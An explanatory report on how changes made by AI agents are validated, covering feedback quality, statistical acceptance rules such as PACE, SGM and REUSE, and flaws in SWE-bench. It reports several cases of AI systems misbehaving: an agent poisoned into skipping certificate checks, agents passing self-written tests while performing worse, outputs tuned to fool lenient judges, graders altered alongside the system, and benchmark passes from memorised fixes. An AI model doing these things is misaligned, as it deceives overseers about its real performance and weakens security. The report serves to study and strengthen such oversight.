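# How changes made by AI systems are validated in software, science, robotics and medicine

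## What has to be checked when an AI system changes something?

Besides answering questions, AI systems built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, now edit source code, design laboratory experiments, tune robots and adjust clinical software. Some also rewrite their own instructions. People call such a system an agent when it takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code or ordering an experiment. Validation means finding out whether a change serves its purpose. How hard this is depends mostly on what a trial can reveal, how soon it does so, how much it costs, and whether people can restore the previous state if it goes wrong.

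An AI agent might edit the routine that charges customers' cards in an online shop, raise the concentration of one reagent in a laboratory that makes proteins, alter the controller that sets how hard a warehouse robot's gripper closes, or lower the threshold of a hospital's sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The alert is a program that scores each patient's vital signs and blood tests and pages a nurse when the score reaches the threshold.

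### One change, four steps

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, divides self-modification into four stages. The system diagnoses a limitation, proposes a revision, tests it, and adopts it if it passes. The same stages fit an agent that modifies something other than itself.

The agent diagnoses a problem from the records it can read. The shop's logs show that some customers paid twice because their connection dropped and their browser sent the request again. Protein yields have levelled off, and the laboratory's agent suspects a shortage of magnesium. The warehouse robot drops glossy parcels. In last year's hospital records, the agent finds patients who developed sepsis without setting off the alert. Any of these diagnoses could be wrong. The parcels might slip because the gripper's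 rubber pads have worn smooth, in which case changing the controller's settings would be the wrong repair.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. The proposed changes are small: a check that blocks a second charge on the same order, a quarter more magnesium, a tighter grip, and a threshold lowered from 0.6 to 0.5. But the new threshold applies to every patient on the ward.

The four cases differ in how they can be tested. The shop's agent can simulate a dropped connection and run thousands of stored test cases within minutes. A laboratory robot can fill some wells of a plate with the old mix and some with the new, and compare them the next morning. The tighter grip can be tested thousands of times in a physics simulation, but simulated cardboard is only an approximation, so the grip must eventually be tested on real parcels. For the alert, the agent can replay old records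 and count how many more patients the lower threshold would have flagged and how many more of the alarms would have been false. The records can't show what the nurses would have done about those alarms, or whether any patient would have lived longer.

An acceptance rule then turns the test results into a decision. The rule might be "adopt if every test passes", "adopt if yield rises by 5%", or a committee's vote. An adopted change stays in force until a person or another agent removes it.

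### Lasting changes and single outputs

For validation purposes, a change is one that outlasts the task that prompted it. An AI-modified system is one whose code, parameters, procedure or settings an AI system has changed, whether the AI system modified itself or something else. Many checks on AI instead concern a single output. For example, a nurse who spots a wrong dose in an AI-written summary of a patient's notes can resolve the problem by correcting the summary.

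*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its definition, which counts an update only if it has a persistent effect on how the agent acts. This excludes an agent that merely follows an instruction for the moment. In an example from Pu and colleagues, a coding agent keeps submitting edits that it hasn't tested. A reminder to run the tests this time is a temporary adjustment. The change is lasting if the agent writes the reminder into its standing instructions, tries the new version on held-out tasks (tasks hidden from the person or system proposing the change) and keeps it. The new instruction then applies to every later edit.

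Bad instructions can persist as well as good ones. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits another and can edit its own editing procedure. The benchmark that guided those edits contained poisoned tasks with self-signed security certificates. In response, the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Correcting one piece of insecure code would not have removed the instruction.

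The checks needed also depend on which part of the system changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, from changes to the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse. An agent may also revise the procedure it uses to make later changes, and a mistake there can affect all of them. Checking such a revision therefore means checking the later changes that the revised procedure generates and accepts.

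### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation, though people often confuse them. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in the place where they use it. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA expresses the distinction as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers and technicians generally run verification tests in a controlled environment against the approved requirements, while in validation tests typical users try the product under realistic or simulated conditions.

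After the change, the sepsis alert is specified to page a nurse whenever the score reaches 0.5, and a programmer can verify that in an afternoon. Validating the alert requires finding out whether patients with sepsis on this ward, with these nurses, get treatment sooner and do better. They might not, even if the alert works exactly as specified.

NIST's *Outline* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's plan for a standard on testing AI, takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international quality-management standard. It adds that validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the user. With AI, the developer often understands the model but is unlikely to know how the eventual user will apply it, while the user knows the application but lacks the technical insight. An agent that proposes a new alert threshold from old records is in roughly the developer's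 position.

Validation also goes out of date when a design or its setting changes. NASA tells engineers not to rely on a reused product's record when they put it into a different system, so a grip setting that worked in one warehouse needs a new trial in a warehouse full of bottles. NASA runs its verification programme for a design once, provided the design doesn't change, and an agent breaks that condition each time it changes the design. However, *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, describes exhaustive testing as generally infeasible and favours repeating validation in proportion to risk.

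### Five properties of feedback

How much a trial can show about a change depends on how closely the feedback tracks the goal, how long the feedback takes to arrive, whether anyone can attribute an effect to the change, how much each trial costs, and whether anyone can undo it.

Nearly all feedback is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome someone cares about. Passing tests stand in for correct charges on real cards, thirty successful grasps for a year of undamaged deliveries, and the share of sepsis cases that an alert flags for survival. The last is a rather poor proxy, since a flag helps only if someone acts on it in time. Even a direct measurement covers only the case that was measured, as a real counterpart of the reagent example shows. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and had it search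 for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. Production cost fell by 40%, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports 27% more protein per litre. But the cost figure, $422 a gram according to R&D World, is for a fluorescent protein that is a standard benchmark in the field, and the same mix may not be the cheapest for other proteins.

Delay is the time between adopting a change and learning its effect on the outcome. Software tests finish in minutes, but a double charge may go unnoticed until a customer reads a bank statement. The GPT-5 laboratory ran six rounds of experiments in six months, or about one a month. It can take weeks to learn whether a patient with sepsis survives, and longer to collect enough cases for a comparison.

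Attribution fails most often because of confounding, in which a third factor affects both who or what receives a change and the outcome, so people misjudge the effect. The hospital may introduce the new threshold first on the wards with the most nurses, where patients might have done better anyway. The shop may release its new routine first to customers with the latest app, whose connections rarely drop. The laboratory robot may put every new mix at the edge of the plate, where liquid evaporates faster, and the new grip may get the morning's parcels, which are lighter. Random assignment guards against all of these problems. So does running the old and new versions on identical inputs, which is easy in software but impossible on a hospital ward.

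The time and money each trial takes limit how many can be run. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that computation alone can check an idea in mathematics, while biology needs experiments, which are slower and more expensive. Automation narrows the difference. OpenAI's system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, about 62 to a plate. Trials are also limited in robotics, because a robot arm tries one grasp at a time, and in medicine, because a hospital has only the patients who come in.

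Reversibility is how fully anyone can restore the state before a change or trial, which includes undoing its effects on the outside world. All four changes are easy to undo by putting back the old file or number, but their effects may not be. The laboratory can buy more reagent, but nobody can undo a crushed hand or the hours that a patient with sepsis went untreated.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives an earlier list of this kind: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score. Wei is concerned with which tasks AI can learn, and a failed attempt at a puzzle does no harm and has an obvious author. A change to a working system can do harm, and it may be unclear who or what made it, so attribution and reversibility also belong on the list.

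For the four examples, the properties come out roughly as follows.

| Domain and example | Closeness to the goal | Delay | Attribution | Cost per trial | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: payment routine | Close for the cases in the tests, unknown for the rest | Minutes for tests, days or weeks for faults in live use | Easy: old and new code can run on the same inputs | Very low | Full for the code, partial for money already moved |
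| Laboratory: reagent concentration | Close for the protein measured, looser for others | Hours to weeks per round | Good with controls and random placement | Moderate, lower with automation | Materials are lost, but a new sample starts afresh |
| Robotics: grasp controller | Loose in simulation, close on hardware for the objects tried | Seconds per grasp, months for wear | Fair: objects, surfaces and wear all vary | Very low in simulation, high on hardware | Full for the controller, none for an injury |
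| Medicine: sepsis alert | Loose for alert accuracy, close for patient outcomes | Instant on old records, weeks to months for outcomes | Hard: staffing, patients and treatment change too | Low on old records, high on live wards | Full for the threshold, none for harm to a patient |

Several cells hold two answers, and the answers can vary more within a domain than between domains. Code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system that can't affect anything outside itself, is about as safe to experiment on as anything gets. Code that moves money is different because, as Pu and colleagues note, restoring the code doesn't reverse actions already taken. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) similarly point out in *Can You Undo It?* that a saved copy of a file can't reverse a payment. They sorted 536 software tools available to AI agents into five classes by how far someone could undo the result. Of the 203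 tools outside the lowest-risk class, 31 were in the class for exact restoration and 115 were in the most severe class. The proportions are uncertain because these are draft labels from a small laboratory, and one coauthor's AI-assisted review matched only 75 of the 148 it rated. Even so, the results show wide variation within software alone. Testing a threshold on old patient records is more like running sandboxed code than running live payment code is.

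### Two ways to decide wrongly

When feedback is imperfect, an acceptance rule can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is adopting a change that doesn't help or does harm. For example, the shop adopts its duplicate check, but the check also blocks the second instalment on an order, or the hospital adopts a threshold that triggers so many alarms that the nurses stop responding. False rejection is discarding a change that would have helped. For example, the better mix is rejected because an air bubble spoiled its wells, or the warehouse gives up a good grip setting because two of the twenty test parcels already had torn seams.

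In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyze the errors made by programs that mark a model's answers right or wrong during training. They use one error rate for wrong answers that the program accepts and another for correct answers that it rejects. The two rates can differ, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show how common each kind of error is.

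*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives a small example of false acceptance. It covers upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a physical body. In its test, a screening step caught six of eight deliberately faulty upgrades and let the other two through. Eight is too few to support a general rate, and the paper acknowledges that the same people designed both the faults and the categories the screen looks for.

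Pu and colleagues point out that a stricter rule may reduce false acceptances but miss real improvements. Which error is worse depends largely on whether the effects can be reversed. In a sandbox, a false acceptance wastes a few minutes before the old version is restored. On a hospital ward, it can harm a patient, but so can wrongly rejecting a new threshold that would have caught cases the old one missed.

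### Changes made by people and changes made by AI

Much of the evidence about changes to clinical tools and vehicle software concerns changes made by people, and there is less direct evidence about changes made by AI. The survey by Pu and colleagues includes MedRSI, a clinical agent that discovers new tools and registers them after checks across groups of patients, and RoboFoundry, which retains skills and transfers them from one robot to another. Pu and colleagues still want independent patient-level validation of MedRSI and evidence that RoboFoundry is physically safe beyond the tasks already tried.

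Much of the older evidence still applies to changes made by AI systems. A patient who gets antibiotics three hours late fares the same whether a person or an AI system set the threshold, and a simulator that models friction inaccurately does so for every controller. Control groups and random assignment also work the same way. The differences are in the number of changes, their speed and how easily people can understand them.

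A hospital team might adjust an alert twice a year, while an agent can propose hundreds of settings in an afternoon. An acceptance rule that lets through 5% of useless changes will, on average, accept one of twenty useless proposals and fifty of a thousand. Frequent changes also make it harder to tell which revision produced a result. If the agent revises the alert every week and the hospital needs 30 days to learn whether patients survived, four more revisions will have taken effect before the first result arrives, and nobody can confidently match the later results to a revision.

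Legibility is harder to measure. When an engineer changes a threshold, colleagues can ask why. When an agent edits code or a prompt, people can at least read the edit if they have time. A change to a model's parameters is a long list of altered numbers, and NIST notes that the complexity of large models makes it harder for people to explain and trace individual outputs. Reviewers who can't read a change can judge it only by its tests. An acceptance rule that worked well enough for human engineers may have depended on someone noticing an absurd edit before any test ran.

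## Why can a change pass its tests without being an improvement?

A useless change can pass its tests by luck, or because the tests measure the wrong thing. Adding test cases makes a lucky pass less likely, and statisticians can quantify the risk that remains. If the tests measure the wrong thing, adding cases doesn't correct that and makes the result look more convincing.

### Luck over many proposals

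Suppose an agent proposes 200 useless changes to the hospital's sepsis alert, and the hospital tests each one with a 5% false-acceptance rate. The hospital will adopt ten of them on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance that it adopts none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Even if the agent also proposes ten changes that would work and the test accepts eight of them, the hospital will adopt about 18 changes, more than half of them useless.

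Many self-improving agents use an even looser rule and keep any change that raises the score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out what this rule does when no proposal is better than the original. Each proposal gets a partly random score, and the agent keeps it if it beats the best so far. Counting the original's score as the first, the i-th score is the highest yet with probability 1/i, so the expected number of adoptions from N proposals is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(N + 1). This is 2.9 for 25 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. Adoptions are few, but each one raises the reported score. After 99 proposals, with normally distributed errors, the last version adopted scores 2.51 standard deviations above the original on average. If chance alone gives benchmark scores a standard deviation of two points, the agent will report an average gain of about five points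 without any real improvement.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a similar result for small language models that revised their own prompts. The rule was to keep any change that raised the score on a test of 40 problems. When no real gain was available and the models' answers varied at random, the rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to help on 120 new problems. These changes did not always reduce accuracy overall, as the smallest model lost 4.9 points but the largest had no net loss.

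Reusing the same test cases makes this problem worse when the results guide the next proposal. Suppose last year's hospital records happen to contain many sepsis patients with a low temperature. A change that gives low temperature more weight scores well, so the agent's next ten proposals push further in that direction and fit those records for the same accidental reason. Ordinary significance tests assume that whoever chose the candidate did not use the test data, but here the agent used earlier results from that data to develop its proposals.

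In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues address this problem with a method that lets an analyst query a held-out test repeatedly. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any answer reveals about individual cases. Reuse has often done less damage in practice than the theoretical worst case, as Sun, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). In their experiment, 2,000 reused test cases overstated a real gain of about seven percentage points by less than half a point.

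### Betting on a change

A conventional test fixes the number of cases in advance. If the tester instead checks the result after every batch and stops at the first favourable one, the chance of accepting a change that is not an improvement rises well above the nominal 5%. An anytime-valid test keeps that chance within the nominal limit no matter when the tester stops. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

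Evaluators can run the old and new versions on the same cases and ignore the cases where both succeed or both fail. If the change is useless, the new version wins each remaining case with a probability of at most one half. The evaluators start with an amount E = 1 and bet a fraction λ of it on the new version in each remaining case. A win multiplies E by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the average factor for a useless change is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the expected value of E never exceeds 1. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity with this property an e-value.

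The tester accepts the change when E reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the tester will tolerate. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. A gambler who quits as soon as E reaches 20 is still playing a game that doesn't favour the gambler, so the final amount still averages at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching the threshold is therefore at most α. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the tester check E after every case and either stop early or carry on.

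PACE uses this test with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. Eight straight wins are enough to accept a change, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6 and the threshold is 1/α = 20, but a single loss before that raises the requirement to ten wins. The test can miss small improvements. With λ = 0.5, E grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A change that wins 60% is a real improvement, but E tends to shrink because each loss halves it, while each win multiplies it by only 1.5. A smaller λ would catch more of these changes but take longer to accept large improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a fix worth about 18 points of accuracy, PACE gained 14 on average. The keep-if-higher rule gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it adopted were harmful.

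An error rate of 5% per change still permits ten false acceptances in 200 changes. To limit the risk over a whole run, the tester can divide a total error rate δ among the tests. The chance of even one false acceptance is then at most δ, whether or not the tests are independent. Dividing 5% equally among 200 tests gives each one an error rate of 0.025%. This raises the threshold for E from 20 to 4,000, which takes 21 straight wins to reach.

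If nobody knows how many tests there will be, setting the threshold for the kth test at αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)] keeps the total from exceeding δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the terms cancel when added. With δ = 5%, the threshold is 2.5% for the first test, 0.045% for the tenth and about one in 800,000 for the two-hundredth. Passing these tests takes 10, 19 and 34 straight wins at the same stake, respectively. The evidence required grows slowly, so a large improvement can still pass late in the run, but a modest one probably can't.

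### PACE, SGM and REUSE compared

PACE limits the error for each candidate but not for the run as a whole. SGM, described in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), adds the error budget for the whole run. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. SGM requires statistical evidence instead of proof. The agent may use any data to develop a candidate, but must freeze the candidate before it is tested on new random cases. A failed attempt also uses up its share of the budget.

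In one demonstration, SGM supervised the training of an image classifier. Over 25,000 draws, the first proposed change corrected 3,941 wrong answers and introduced 954 new errors, so SGM adopted it. The second change had raised the score on the development images by 0.43 points, but over 25,000 new draws it corrected 401 answers and introduced 405 errors, so SGM kept the old version.

Drawing new cases each time is expensive or impossible in many settings. REUSE, a method from Sun and colleagues, uses one fixed test set for the whole run and tells the agent only which candidate the rule adopted, if any, without giving it a score. The test set can therefore affect later proposals only through the list of these decisions. With K candidates per round and p adoptions in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible lists. The first factor counts the ways to choose the rounds that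 had an adoption, and the second counts the possible winners in those rounds. Given any one list, the next candidates don't depend on the test set's contents, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE divides its error budget over every list that could have occurred.

With a total budget of 5%, eight candidates per round and two earlier adoptions, each comparison in round ten gets only about two parts in a billion. The smallest improvement that REUSE reliably detects is roughly √(2dL/n), where n is the number of test cases, d is the share of cases on which the two versions differ, and L is ln(2/s), with s being the comparison's share of the budget. If the versions differ on 10% of 2,000 cases, the smallest detectable improvement is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 4.5 in the round-ten example. With 10,000 cases, the round-ten figure falls to 2.0.

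| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Good changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | A candidate chosen independently of its test cases; no allowance for reuse | At most α chance of adopting any particular useless change | Small gains that don't reach 1/α before the cases run out |
| SGM | New random cases for each frozen candidate, and a grader that the agent can't alter | At most δ chance of adopting even one useless change in the run | Modest gains, especially late in the run |
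| REUSE | One random test set, hidden from the agent except for the adoption decisions | The same as SGM, with the test set reused | Gains below a threshold that rises with each round and adoption |

Sun and colleagues compared the approaches on a program that predicts forest cover, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. In 30 runs with 2,000 test cases, always keeping the highest-scoring version produced about 390 adoptions, 75 of them false, and a final gain of 7.04 points. A PACE-like rule made 4 false adoptions and gained 6.45 points. An SGM-like rule, which split the error budget equally, made no false adoptions but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE also made none and gained 7.02 points. With 10,000 test cases, all four finished within 0.4 points of each other.

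The PACE-like and SGM-like rules were simplified stand-ins, so the comparison doesn't fairly rank the originals. Keeping the best scorer did as well in the end as REUSE. False adoptions barely reduced accuracy on this task, and a strict rule matters more when each useless change carries some risk.

Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that confirming a candidate on new data matters more than how the budget is divided. On a numerical task, a quick screen of eight cases let at least one useless change through in 76.5% of runs. Neither SGM nor a plain 5% test of each candidate let any through in 2,000 runs, and the plain test used fewer resources. SGM's strictness also makes it miss more real improvements. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a change that won 55% of comparisons passed a 5% test 29% of the time, given at most 512 comparisons, but passed less than 5% of the time at the level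 SGM sets for its tenth attempt. No test at that level and sample size could have passed it more than 15% of the time.

### When the agent writes its own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games, write tests for those programs, and revise both over ten rounds. A hidden evaluation measured how well the programs played. At the end, all 35 combinations of model and game scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than random moves would have. In one Breakout run, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of its own tests.

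Even without cheating, an agent can write a faulty program that passes its own tests. If it misjudges how the ball bounces in Breakout, it will base both the program and the tests on that mistake. Allowing the agent only to tighten its tests didn't solve the problem, and four of the six models compared ended with lower Breakout scores than they had without the restriction.

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL, which adds a hidden audit. The audit compares the new version with the current one and returns to the agent only its decision to accept or reject the change. In a small comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average Breakout score across four models rose from 7.7 without protection to 15.4 with SEAL. But a gate that used the agent's own tests, and kept the old version when they failed, reached 13.9. Much of the benefit in this comparison came from not overwriting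 a working program. In a larger set of runs, the agent's own tests were less reliable, and for GPT-5.5 the gate that used them did no better than no protection.

A hidden audit can also be wrong. SEAL once accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the hidden game score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL also tolerates a small measured loss at each step, and these losses can add up. Successive updates to clinical software raise the same concern.

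Tests can also mislead by covering only the failures that prompted a change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that accounts for possible losses on tasks the agent used to complete. The overall gain is at least L − (1 − Z)D, where L is what the previously failed tasks add to the overall score, Z is the current failure rate, and D is the average change allowed on tasks that used to succeed. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change adds five points to its overall score by fixing some of them. If scores on the old successes may move by four points, the agent loses 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points in the worst case, leaving a gain of 1.8. This condition becomes too strict for a very good agent, which has so few failures left to fix that no change can gain enough to offset the worst-case loss, even if the actual loss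 is zero.

### Judges that pass failures

Where no program can check the answers, a language model often judges them. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same.

A lenient judge can get a comparison backwards. Let s be the true success rate of the current version and f the probability that the judge passes one of its failures. Let s′ and f′ be the same quantities for the new version, and assume that the judge never fails a success. The reported failure rate is then (1 − s)(1 − f) for the current version and (1 − s′)(1 − f′) for the new one. The new version looks better when f′ > 1 − (1 − s)(1 − f)/(1 − s′), even if it is actually worse (s′ < s).

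Suppose the current version succeeds 80% of the time, the new one succeeds 70% of the time, and the judge passes every success and 10% of the current version's failures. The new version wins if the judge passes more than 40% of its failures. If the judge passes the same share of both versions' failures, the better version still wins, but by a smaller margin. A worse version can therefore win if it makes failures more persuasive, for example by making wrong answers longer and more confident. An agent that keeps every change that raises the pass rate will tend to accumulate such changes.

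A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chen and colleagues show that an audit overstates the gain in proportion to how much of the first judge's bias it shares, even on new tasks. A model from another company may still make the same mistakes. In a study they cite, judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

Sometimes the evidence given to a judge doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Guo and colleagues express this as a limit on any acceptance rule. The rule's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV (total variation) measures how differently the evidence is distributed for good and bad changes. TV is 1 when the evidence always separates them and 0 when it looks the same for both. At a TV of 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90%, so at least one of them must be 45% or more.

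*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a TV of zero. An agent in a small simulated world has to reach a goal without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four different updates earned the same reward in the same number of steps, but two of them knocked the sushi off. A rule that uses only the reward and the step count can't tell them apart. DoppelVet looks for an alternative update that matches the proposed one on everything the existing rule measures but behaves differently. It runs both from the same starting state and asks a judge whether the proposed update is the less safe of the two. The judge sees them in both orders, because order can affect its answer.

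Duan and colleagues followed 464 starting programs through ten generations of self-modification. With the original rule, 30.39% of the trajectories became less safe at some point, compared with 0.43% with DoppelVet. DoppelVet still kept 89.58% of the safe updates. These tests used simple grid worlds in which a program could search all the alternatives. The effect was much smaller for customer-service agents choosing which notes to keep in memory. The agents broke rules in 34 of 176 conversations with DoppelVet and 40 of 176 with the original rule.

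### When the grader changes as well

Some agents revise the grader along with the rest of the system, so a higher score may mean only that the grader has become more lenient. An evaluator can check for this by saving the old and new versions of the system and scoring each with both the old and new graders. Suppose the old version scores 70 with the old grader and the new version scores 81 with the new one. If the old version scores 82 with the new grader and the new version scores 69 with the old one, the new version is one point lower with either grader, and the apparent gain came from the change in grader. This comparison still fails if both graders share a fault, so the evaluator also needs a reference that the agent can't change, such as answers that experts have checked.

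It's harder still to show that an agent has become better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues audited 114 studies found by searching preprints for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. Twenty-six claimed a better improvement procedure, and 23 of those reported some related comparison. Only 4 ran the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with the same budget.

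Without that design, the procedure's effect can't be separated from the effect of the system it started from. In an example from the audit, two systems both score zero, but any procedure will add 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other. If the old procedure was applied to the first and the new procedure to the second, the new one would look eight times as good even though they are equally effective.

Many studies also lacked basic checks against luck. Of the 90 studies that described their own system as recursively self-improving, 60% tested it on tasks that had played no part in selecting changes, and 22% ran the whole process at least twice and checked the results independently. These percentages may be too high. An AI assistant did most of the classifying, and in a random sample that people also classified, the figures were 45% and 14%. A separate coder classified the comparisons of improvement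 procedures without seeing the first set of classifications.

### A precise answer about the wrong quantity

An error budget controls mistakes about whatever the test measures, but Wu and colleagues say explicitly that it can't fix a badly chosen objective. For example, suppose a test of the sepsis alert replays old records and counts a win whenever one version flags a patient with sepsis and the other doesn't. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 can't lose a case, because every patient who reached the old threshold also reaches the new one. The betting test accepts the change after eight patients, and a one-in-a-million error rate would only raise that to 35.

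The conclusion is correct, since the new threshold does flag more of the patients who have sepsis. But a threshold of zero would also flag more of them, because it would page a nurse about every patient.

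## What do passing software tests leave unchecked?

Software gives faster and cheaper feedback than laboratories, robots or hospitals. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run, rejects some faulty edits within seconds, such as a line that adds a customer's name to a price. Unit tests call single functions with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A regression suite reruns tests accumulated over a project's life to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. An agent can run all these checks on its edits in a sandbox many times a day.

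A pass means the program gave the expected results on the inputs chosen for the tests. Its value as evidence about other inputs depends on which parts of the program the tests ran and whether the expected results were correct.

### Code that ran and code that works

Here is a function from the online shop. It takes ten euros off an order if the customer has a voucher.

```python
def amount_due(price, has_voucher):
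    if has_voucher:
        discount = 10
    return price - discount
```

Suppose the only test runs a 50-euro order with a voucher and expects 40. The test passes, and line coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, is 100%. But any order without a voucher crashes the program, because `discount` never gets a value. Branch coverage, the share of each decision's possible outcomes that the tests exercise, is only 50%, because no test includes an order without a voucher.

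A programmer can fix the crash by setting `discount` to 0 at the start, then add a test that expects 50 euros without a voucher. The two tests now cover both branches. They also follow both complete routes through the function, which gives full path coverage. Yet a customer who uses a voucher on a 5-euro order still owes −5 euros, even though the same path gives the right result for another price.

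Most real programs have too many paths to test. Ten independent yes-or-no decisions in a row have 20 outcomes, and two tests can cover them all if one takes "yes" every time and the other takes "no". But those ten decisions can combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and twenty decisions can combine into more than a million.

Even the −5 euros is a fault only if somebody recognises it as one, because the shop might want to charge nothing, refuse the voucher, or leave the customer five euros in credit. Testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. The shop's manager can quickly decide how the voucher should work. For a program that plans delivery routes, nobody may know the best answer, so a test can check that the van visits every address but perhaps not whether a shorter route exists. An agent that writes its own tests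 acts as its own oracle, which is why the Atari programs in Guo and colleagues' experiment could pass those tests and still play badly.

Some tests also give different results on the same code. Programmers call these tests flaky, and the usual causes are timing, network connections and differences between machines. If each of 1,000 tests fails by accident once in 10,000 runs, about 9.5% of correct changes will fail the suite. Most teams respond by running the failed test again. But a retry can also let through a change that breaks the program only some of the time. If a fault shows up in one run out of ten, the retry will pass nine times out of ten.

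### Wrong patches that pass and correct patches that fail

Well before language models could write patches (edits that repair or extend code), researchers saw that a patch could pass every test and still be wrong. Early repair programs made small edits to faulty code, ran the tests, and kept an edit if every test passed. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches three such programs produced. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting some of the faulty program's functionality. For example, if a program crashes whenever someone uses a certain option, removing the option stops the crash, and the tests pass as long as none of them checks that the option works. The researchers then built a repair program that could only delete functionality, and it produced at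 least as many correct patches as the other three.

SWE-bench tests language models on harder problems, taken from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the developers fixed the bug, and writes a patch. The grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, while others passed both times and check that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked. A patch counts as correct only if it passes them all. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

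Correct patches can fail even this selected set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, each examined by at least six engineers. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the developers' solution that a correct patch doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before any results are compared. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description omitted. One problem comes from a fix for three separate bugs in a mathematical function, but its description mentions only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

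OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and problems whose tests fail correct patches are likely to be among them. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, and the share among the other 362 is unknown. This selection also makes the audit nearly useless for finding tests that are too lax. If a problem's tests accepted wrong patches, o3 would have appeared to solve it, and no engineer would have examined it.

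Part of a high score can also come from memory. A model may pass tests that nobody could pass from the bug report alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The fixes are public, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce a fix or the exact wording of a problem for at least some tasks.

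OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so neither count includes any broken tasks among them.

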